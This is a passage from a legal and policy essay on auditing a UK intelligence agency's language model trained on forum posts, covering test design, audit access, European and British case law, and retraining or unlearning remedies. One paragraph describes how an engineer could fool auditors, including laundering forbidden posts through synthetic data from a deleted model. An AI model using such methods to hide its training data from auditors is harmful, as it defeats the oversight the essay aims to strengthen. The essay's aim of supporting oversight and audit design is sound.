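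The inspector needs about 770 innocent messages of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large. Real messages may differ in subject as well as language, so she could also have fluent speakers rewrite the same messages in the dialect. If the rankings change, the language is the likely cause. Speakers of the dialect should judge which messages are relevant, because a labeller who misunderstands a joke about guns could make the model look better or worse than it is.

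Missed messages are harder to find. If one message in 1,000 is relevant, reading 500 that the model ranked low would probably turn up none, however bad the model was. She could mix in messages that analysts confirmed as relevant in closed investigations, and see where the model ranks them. These messages would over-represent the kinds of case the agency already knows how to find, so the test would probably make the model look better than it is.

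She should repeat the tests with the settings analysts use. How a model treats two groups may change a lot depending on whether it shows 20 results or 2,000.

### What different levels of access allow

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish between access to a model's outputs, to its inner workings, and to information about how the developer built and uses it. For the forum model, the differences would be roughly these:

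| Access | What an inspector could test | What she could not establish |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Accuracy, bias and some markers | Which data went in, or whether she has the model that analysts use |
| Outputs and parameters | Stronger tests for memorised or included posts, and whether the live model has the right fingerprint | Whether the list of training data is complete |
| Parameters, data, code, logs and staff | Everything above, plus sampling, re-running and new reference models | Whether the agency has left out a project or a source |

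*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit should include at least access to outputs, because this provides concrete evidence about the system in use. That minimum is fair for a commercial product whose owner refuses to give more access, but it would be a poor standard for an intelligence agency. Accuracy tests could show that the forum model works well without revealing that the agency had no authority to use half the posts.

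*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI companies. The lowest takes a few weeks to a few months and relies mainly on querying the model. The next takes months and adds internal documents, some continuous monitoring and staff interviews. IPCO could not spend months on every translation tool, but it could do so for a model that identifies people and accept a shorter test for one that sorts documents.

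### Working inside the agency

Secrecy justifies running the tests on the agency's premises, but not letting the agency run them itself. Choi and colleagues suggest using a computer cluster that both sides trust and that isn't connected to any outside network. The agency could provide the machines, and IPCO's cleared testers could install their own software after a security check. The testers would see the posts and parameters there, and take out only totals, error rates and a signed report.

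In a visit to test the forum model, the agency might deposit fingerprints of the data, checkpoints and live model a week before the testers arrive. On the first day, the testers would use random numbers to choose 3,000 posts and a set of training blocks. The machines would re-run the blocks overnight while the testers read posts and interview the engineer. The testers would then run the marker and accuracy tests, and compare the fingerprint of the model on an analyst's screen with that of the model they tested. If something didn't match, they could ask for more blocks before leaving.

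Agencies may object that testers would learn which languages or targets the model covers, but IPCO's inspectors already see material at least as sensitive. Finding people who can do the work, pass the clearance and remain independent is a more serious difficulty. Someone on loan from GCHQ would know the systems best but might be reluctant to embarrass a future manager, so a team should include at least one person from outside the agencies.

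Even this team could miss a determined deception. It cannot test a model it does not know about, or re-run training done on a contractor's computers. An engineer could add a few posts to one block and hope the testers choose other blocks. She could also describe stolen records as public, and their fingerprints would still match.

The engineer could hide her use of the forbidden posts more subtly by training a first model on them, having it write several million artificial posts, and then deleting the model. She could then train a second model on the artificial posts and declare them as her training data. The testers would find few or no real posts in their sample, and re-running the training would reproduce the second model exactly. The markers might have disappeared in the rewriting. To discover the first model, the testers would have to ask where the artificial posts came from and look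 for the computing time used to make them.

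## Challenging unlawful training in court and removing its results

Testers might find that the agency trained its forum model on 50,000 posts about illness that its authorisation excluded. IPCO could report this, but if a woman who wrote some of the posts wanted a ruling, she would normally have to go to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. To get more than an apology, she would have to persuade the tribunal that the training interfered with her privacy and that deleting the posts would not remedy the interference.

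### How the European Court measures intrusion

British courts must take account of judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life and correspondence. A state may interfere with them only when the interference is in accordance with the law and necessary in a democratic society for an aim such as national security.

The leading judgment is the European Court of Human Rights' *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, from May 2021. It concerned Britain's interception law before the 2016 Act and did not deal with AI training. The judges divided bulk interception into four stages, while recognising that real systems do not always follow that order. The forum project has a rough equivalent of each:

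| Stage | Bulk interception | Training on the forum |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | The agency intercepts messages and keeps them at first | The agency copies and keeps the posts |
| Selection | Software applies search terms, such as an email address | None, because the software uses every post |
| Examination | Analysts read the selected messages | Staff read the posts they label |
| Use | The agency keeps data and uses or shares the "final product" | The agency keeps, uses or shares the model |

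Britain argued before the European Court of Human Rights that the only meaningful interference with privacy could come when staff selected messages for examination. In *Centrum för Rättvisa v. Sweden*, decided the same day as the British case, the Swedish government denied that the earlier stages interfered with privacy at all. The court disagreed with both governments, holding that Article 8 applies at every stage and that the intrusion grows as the process continues.

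According to the European Court of Human Rights, storing information about someone's private life interferes with their right to respect for private life, even if the information is in a code that only a computer and a few specialists can interpret. Safeguards matter more when software processes personal data, and most when an analyst reads messages or studies information about a particular person. Public forum posts may also be protected, because the court held in *Rotaru v. Romania* (2000) that public information can fall within private life if the authorities systematically collect and store it.

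### Where training fits

An agency could use these judgments to argue that training needs only light control:

1. Intrusion grows as data moves towards examination by a person.
2. Nobody reads most of the posts used for training.
3. Training therefore belongs with the early stages, where the intrusion is small.
4. A small intrusion needs only modest safeguards.

The court said that intrusion grows over a process that continues after a person reads the messages, as the agency keeps data, uses what it has produced and perhaps shares it. People do read the labelled sample, but nobody reads most of the posts.

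But training isn't necessarily an early stage. The judges' example of a less significant interference was intercepting communications and immediately discarding parts of them. The engineer keeps all the posts, runs each through the model three times and makes something the agency may use for years. The court also cited the Venice Commission, a group of legal experts that advises the Council of Europe. The commission thought the main intrusion in bulk interception came when agencies processed stored personal data or gained access to it, and training is a form of processing.

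The woman could make the opposite argument, that the model is a "final product" and training is therefore among the most serious stages. An agency can keep and share a model as it would an intelligence report, but the argument probably goes too far for an ordinary search model. The court wanted the strongest safeguards where someone learns about a particular person, and an analyst can't learn about her from a model that has memorised nothing about her.

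It seems more accurate to treat training as a separate branch, one that turns collected data into a lasting product without search terms and mostly without examination. For most forum users, training intrudes more than software that discards their posts but less than an analyst who reads them. If the model has memorised the woman's post, or can recognise her writing under another name, the intrusion is much closer to examination.

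Even a modest intrusion needs suitable safeguards. The European Court of Human Rights required "end-to-end safeguards", which means that the state must assess necessity and proportionality at each stage. An independent body must authorise the operation when the agency defines its purpose and scope, and independent bodies must also supervise and review it. The court criticised Britain for having no independent authorisation, for leaving the categories of search terms out of warrant applications, and for not requiring prior internal approval of search terms linked to a particular person.

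A training run has no search terms to list. The nearest equivalent would be an application that describes the data and the type of model, with extra approval required for a model that identifies people. A claimant could argue that Part 7A fails this standard when an agency adds a dataset to a category for capability development, because no independent person then defines the scope of the particular training run. The government could answer that the court was considering private messages, whereas Part 7A covers data in which people have little expectation of privacy. This answer is weaker for data that qualifies for Part 7A only because of its intended use.

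The Information Law and Policy Centre's *Not So Grand* (2021) criticised the court for no longer treating access to data as "a separate and further interference". Under the earlier approach, the woman could have argued that training was a new intrusion that needed its own justification. Germany's constitutional court treats some police data analysis this way. Under the sliding scale, she has to argue how serious the training was compared with everything else the agency did.

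### What later European judgments add

Duroy and Scheinin (2026) argue in *National Security as Exception* that the court has effectively abandoned structured proportionality review in mass surveillance cases. They say it now treats national security as a practical exception to Article 8 instead of an aim that governments must justify pursuing. If they are right, a claimant is more likely to succeed by arguing that a safeguard was missing than by arguing that an agency should not train on the posts at all.

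Duroy and Scheinin are more hopeful about *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), which concerned a law requiring messaging services to store users' communications and help the authorities decrypt them. They read the judgment as recognising a core of privacy that no security argument can override. A translation model trained on public posts is unlikely to intrude on that core, but a system that could identify every anonymous writer in a country might, though the court has not established that.

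By June 2026, the court had only one known judgment on facial recognition and none on algorithmic video surveillance. In that case, the judges expressly avoided deciding whether the technology could be justified in general. A tribunal considering the forum model would therefore have to reason mostly from interception cases.

### British rulings on bulk datasets

Under the Convention, a surveillance law must be accessible and its effects foreseeable. It must set out an agency's powers clearly, though people need not know when the agency will watch them. In October 2016 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal applied this requirement to bulk personal datasets in a case brought by Privacy International. It held that the agencies' use of these datasets had breached Article 8 until the practice became public in March 2015, but that the regime was lawful after that.

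This ruling would help someone challenge training under secret rules. For low/no datasets, the government could point out that the 2025 code mentions building and testing machine-learning models. That defence would be harder for private datasets under Part 7, because the main code gives much less notice of training. But the government could correct the fault by publishing better rules, as publicity did in 2015. The claimant might then win a ruling about the past while the agency kept using the model.

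In January 2023 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2023) ruled on MI5's failure "over a considerable period of time" to follow statutory safeguards for personal data. Liberty and Privacy International brought the case, which concerned bulk personal datasets and communications data in parts of MI5's computer systems. 11KBW (2023), a barristers' chambers, reports that MI5 conceded it had not followed the rules on retaining, reviewing and deleting data in those systems between 2016 and 2019. According to Liberty's *Landmark Snoopers’ Charter ruling exposes years of rule-breaking by MI5* (2023), MI5 continued despite knowing of "very serious failings".

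The tribunal declared that MI5 had acted unlawfully but did not quash the warrants, and a challenge to unlawful training could end the same way. An engineer could easily leave copies of training files in a system like MI5's, and an agency that cannot reliably delete a dataset will probably struggle to list every model trained on it.

The Investigatory Powers Tribunal also found that MI5 had breached its duty of candour in Privacy International's earlier case by failing to give the court the full relevant facts. In February 2023 Privacy International applied to reopen that case. According to the tribunal, the group wanted a ruling that MI5's regimes for bulk datasets and communications data had been unlawful until 2019. The judges in 2016 had assessed the safeguards without knowing how badly MI5 was applying them.

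Liberty separately challenged the 2016 Act in the High Court, because the tribunal cannot declare an Act of Parliament incompatible with the Convention. The court rejected its human rights challenge to the bulk powers in 2019. In 2022 Liberty won a narrower argument, based on EU law, that the agencies need independent approval to obtain communications data for criminal investigations. After these rulings, a challenge to a specific use, such as training an identification model under a broad category, has better prospects than another challenge to the bulk powers as a whole.

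### Who can complain

The woman would not need conclusive proof that the agency used her posts. *Legal Constraints*, a chapter of a British review of surveillance law, explains that a claimant need only show that an interference is reasonably likely. People abroad can also complain. Privacy International's *Judgment says that UK cannot digitally spy on people outside its borders* describes a European ruling in favour of applicants outside Britain. The court held that the level of persuasion required "cannot be unreasonably high".

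A claimant needs some reason to suspect the agency, which has no general duty to tell her that it copied a forum containing her data. The European Court of Human Rights has long tolerated such secrecy. Its *Mass surveillance* describes how the court upheld a German surveillance law that did not require the authorities to inform people afterwards in every case.

Campaign groups can bring cases about a practice without identifying every person affected. The tribunal can decide legal questions on assumed facts, so it could assume that the agency trained a model on the forum and rule on whether this would be lawful. This approach would suit many disputes about training, including whether training counts as examination, because the answer does not depend on which forum the agency copied.

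The woman might learn less from an individual complaint. If the tribunal investigates in secret and rejects the complaint, it normally tells her only that it has made no determination in her favour. This could mean either that the agency never held her posts or that it used them lawfully.

Someone who wrote none of the training data could also have a complaint. If the search model wrongly ranked an innocent dialect speaker's emails at the top of an analyst's list, the speaker could challenge the search of her emails. The tribunal might then have to examine the training to find out why the model made the mistake.

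### Secrecy in court

Agencies usually neither confirm nor deny what they have done in a particular case. The High Court's *HM Attorney General for England and Wales v BBC* (2025) explains why this policy protects informers. If the government denied that one person was an agent but refused to comment on another, the refusal might endanger the second person.

An agency could make a similar argument about training data. If it denied copying three forums and refused to discuss a fourth, suspects might infer that it had copied the fourth and leave. This is a reasonable objection to publishing a list of sources. But the agencies have already disclosed that they build models with bulk datasets, so it is a poor reason for refusing to discuss whether the law allows training at all.

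The High Court repeated an earlier judge's warning that the policy of neither confirming nor denying "is not a legal principle". Courts must decide whether the reasons for it outweigh other interests. In *Kanev and Bulgarian Helsinki Committee v. Bulgaria* (2026), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of Article 8 after Bulgaria's security agency refused to disclose whether it had gathered data about the applicants. An unexplained refusal may therefore by itself breach Article 8, though the ruling does not require every agency to answer every request.

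Courts can also hear secret evidence in closed hearings that exclude the claimant. In the High Court, security-cleared lawyers called special advocates represent the excluded party's interests. The tribunal can ask its own counsel to do similar work. Both can question an agency's account, but they depend heavily on the documents the agency supplies.

Special advocates' access to documents isn't always secure. Matrix Chambers' *Judgment on Government Legal Department removal of sensitive material from Special Advocate* describes a case in which MI6 lawyers gave the instruction to retrieve secret documents from a special advocate. The judge did not conclude that MI6 staff had an improper purpose, but he had serious concerns and identified five ways in which the government bodies involved had acted unsatisfactorily. In a case about training, the advocate would also need a security-cleared technical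 expert and enough time to examine the logs.

### When the agency's evidence is wrong

The Agent X case shows why a court should not rely on an agency's statement alone. Witness A, a deputy director who had worked at MI5 for 18 years, gave false evidence that the agency had neither confirmed nor denied the informer's role. When special advocates asked questions in 2022, MI5 stood by the account and added more detail. The evidence misled the tribunal, the special advocates, IPCO and, in two sets of proceedings, the High Court.

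The truth emerged only because the BBC journalist, Daniel De Simone, produced notes and recordings of his conversations with MI5. MI5 commissioned an internal and an external investigation, which both concluded that nobody had deliberately tried to mislead the court. In July 2025 the High Court found serious procedural flaws in these investigations and would not rely on their conclusions. A further investigation under IPCO reported in July 2026 that others in MI5 had known about the disclosure to the journalist, and that the agent's file contained evidence that should have prompted more questions.

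A forum user would have no record of a training run, so she could not contradict an agency witness who swore, honestly but wrongly, that staff had removed the posts about illness before training.

The High Court's guidance would reduce this risk. Under it, evidence should come from the person with the most direct knowledge of what happened. If a senior official speaks for the organisation instead, the statement should name the people who supplied the information and explain how far anyone independently checked it. The tribunal should go further in a training case and ask for the original logs and file fingerprints. It could then get security-cleared testers to re-run part of the training and look for the illness posts.

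The sanctions for false evidence appear weak. On 3 November 2026 the High Court decided that contempt proceedings against MI5 or its officers would not be in the public interest, according to The Straits Times' *UK spy agency MI5 will not face contempt case for misleading evidence* (2026). The court left open the possibility of police passing evidence of a crime to prosecutors. MI5's director general, Ken McCallum, repeated his apology for the agency's "serious failures".

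Green, in *Spies and judges*, found parts of the decision unconvincing. The court had worried that a fine would take resources away from fighting terrorism, but Green pointed out that water companies and charities are fined even though they could put the money to better use. He accepted that the court could not just adopt another investigator's findings. He is right that a public body's spending needs should not excuse it from the law, though a fine paid with public money might change agencies' behaviour less than requiring them to produce the original records.

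### What the code requires the agency to delete

If an analyst finds posts in a low/no dataset that are too private for it, section 226D of the Act applies. Under *Bulk personal datasets*, the agency must stop work on that part of the dataset and treat it as if its authorisation had been cancelled. If the discovery changes the assessment of the whole dataset, the agency must cancel the entire authorisation. It can hold the data while deleting it. To keep some of the material lawfully, it may apply for a new authorisation within five working days.

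These removal rules do not mention models already trained on the data. The duty to stop anything "in the process of being done" would clearly apply to a training run still under way, but not to a finished one. The woman could argue that each search with the model continues to use her posts, but that argument is much stronger if tests show the model still contains them.

The destruction rule in *Bulk personal datasets* is more useful because it covers "all copies, extracts and summaries" of data the agency can no longer justify keeping. If testers can recover the woman's post from the model, it is reasonable to treat the model as holding a copy or extract. If they recover nothing, the agency could fairly deny that the model summarises her post.

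The agency might try to satisfy the rule by adding a filter that stops the model from displaying the post. For the purposes of the Act, destroying data means deleting it so that access is impossible, and the code does not require destroying the hardware. A filter would not meet that definition if an engineer with the parameters could switch it off.

Adding a paragraph to the code could close much of this gap. When an agency deletes unsuitable training data, it should have to list every model trained on that data, test each model before the deletion, and tell IPCO whether it will keep, retrain or destroy that model. The agency already has to keep a list of the Part 7A datasets it destroyed in the previous 12 months, so it could record the affected models there too.

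### Retraining the model

The agency could respond to the illness posts in four ways:

| Response | Effect on the model | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Delete only the posts | None | The agency keeps whatever it gained from them |
| Apply unlearning | Reduces their influence by an uncertain amount | Someone may be able to recover what the model seemed to forget |
| Retrain without them | The new model never sees them | More computing and testing, and old copies may survive |
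| Destroy the model | Removes it from use completely | The agency also loses what it learned from lawful posts |

Deleting the posts a model was trained on stops staff from reading them or training on them again, but it doesn't change the model, and it makes it harder to test whether the model has memorised them.

Retraining is the most reliable way to keep a lawful version of the forum model. With ordinary software, the main run would take about seven hours on the OPEN-1B hardware. The engineer would also need to repeat the later training stage and the accuracy tests, but this is a small amount of work to correct 50,000 mistakes.

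She probably couldn't save much time by returning to an earlier checkpoint (a saved version of the model). If the illness posts were scattered randomly through the data, about one post in 790 would be one of them, and the first batch of 1,000 would have roughly a 72% chance of containing at least one. Almost every checkpoint would already have been trained on some of them.

Engineers can prepare for deletions by dividing the data before training. Bourtoule and colleagues tested this in *Machine Unlearning* (2021) by training separate models on separate parts of a dataset and combining their answers. Removing a record then meant retraining only the affected model, sometimes from a checkpoint. This was 4.63 times as fast as complete retraining on a dataset of purchases and 2.45 times as fast on pictures of house numbers. Both tests used classifiers, which are much simpler than the forum model.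 If the engineer put each board in a separate part, she could easily remove the illness board, but each model would have less text to learn from and the combined system might be less accurate.

### Whether unlearning works

Unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular data without starting again. One common method reverses the usual training step by adding the term for an unwanted post, g, instead of subtracting it:

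θ(new) = θ(old) + η × g

Engineers can try to remove a post's influence from a model with training steps that make the model worse at predicting that post. Too many of these steps can damage the whole model, so engineers often combine them with more training on data they are allowed to keep.

In *MUSE* (2024), Shi, Lee and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on language models with 7 billion parameters, using news articles and Harry Potter books. Most methods reduced the models' ability to reproduce the text or answer questions about it. But all except one had severe privacy leakage, meaning a test could still detect signs that the removed text had been in the training data. The methods also struggled with repeated removal requests and large amounts of text, and an intelligence agency might face both.

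Retraining can also restore information that a model seems to have lost. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) used unlearning methods to try to remove a set of facts from models, then retrained the models on some of those facts. They tested the models on the remaining facts, which nobody could work out from the ones used for retraining. The models regained 88% of their original accuracy, so the unlearning had mostly hidden the information instead of removing it.

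Even routine compression can undo unlearning. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) that methods designed to preserve a model's general usefulness left an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge. Compressing the models to 4 bits per parameter raised this to 83%. An inspector could test the full-sized forum model and find no trace of the woman's post, while a compressed copy on an analyst's laptop still reproduced it.

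These experiments used books, news and sets of facts, so the percentages may not apply to a single forum post that appeared three times in the training data. Newer methods may also perform better. An agency that proposes unlearning should compare the result with a model trained without the posts, and test it after further training and compression as well as with ordinary questions. For the forum project, building that comparison model would require the retraining that unlearning is supposed to avoid. Unlearning makes more sense as a temporary measure, or for a very large model that would take months to replace.

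### American orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has required companies to delete algorithms and models derived from personal data, as well as the data itself. In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica, which had obtained Facebook users' data deceptively, to destroy the data and any algorithms derived from it. Its 2021 settlement with Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, required the company to delete facial recognition models developed with users' photos.

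Later settlements applied the same remedy to other kinds of data. In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms built with information it had unlawfully collected from children through a weight-loss app. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete images from its facial recognition system and any algorithms developed with them, and to tell other companies to do the same.

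The Everalbum order covered models developed even partly with the affected data. The FTC did not need to show that anyone could recover a photo from them, so it did not have to settle whether a model still holds personal data. The reasoning is that a company should not profit from something it built unlawfully. This principle would be useful for intelligence agencies too, because they might otherwise find it worthwhile to train a model unlawfully and apologise afterwards.

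The comparison has limits. Companies agreed to most of these orders in settlements, so judges have rarely ruled on the remedy in seriously contested cases. The FTC also has no power over British intelligence agencies. Losing a model mainly costs a company money, but withdrawing an agency's model could put other people at risk by making threats harder to find.

### What the tribunal could order

Section 67 of the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 allows the tribunal to award compensation, quash a warrant, order the destruction of records and make other orders it thinks fit. A model might not be a "record" about the woman, but the power to make other orders seems wide enough to cover it. The European Court's remedies are usually more limited. In the Bulgarian case, it considered the finding of a violation sufficient redress for the non-financial harm.

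The tribunal's order should depend on what went wrong. If the agency had no authority to use any of the forum posts, the tribunal should normally require it to destroy the model and any later models that depend on it, including any trained on artificial posts generated by the first. If only the use of the 50,000 illness posts was unlawful, the agency could retrain without them and destroy the old version. If an authorisation had expired a few days before training because of a clerical error, and a commissioner would clearly have renewed it, destroying an otherwise acceptable model might be excessive.

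If the agency says that analysts need the old model for an urgent investigation, the tribunal could give the agency two weeks to retrain, limit use of the old model to that investigation and ask IPCO to supervise. A general claim that the model is useful should not justify a delay, particularly when retraining takes less than a day.

The tribunal should order the agency to keep the posts, logs and affected model in sealed storage before deleting them. Testers could use them to check the replacement, and the woman's lawyers might need them for an appeal. The Act permits holding unauthorised data in order to delete it, but that may not cover this storage, so the order should expressly allow it and set an end date.

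The agency would then have to find the other copies, including any on contractors' computers or portable drives. IPCO could look for files with the old model's fingerprint, but a compressed or adapted copy would have a different one, so inspectors would also need the transfer records. If a foreign partner has a copy, the tribunal can order the British agency to ask the partner to delete it, but it cannot compel the partner to comply.
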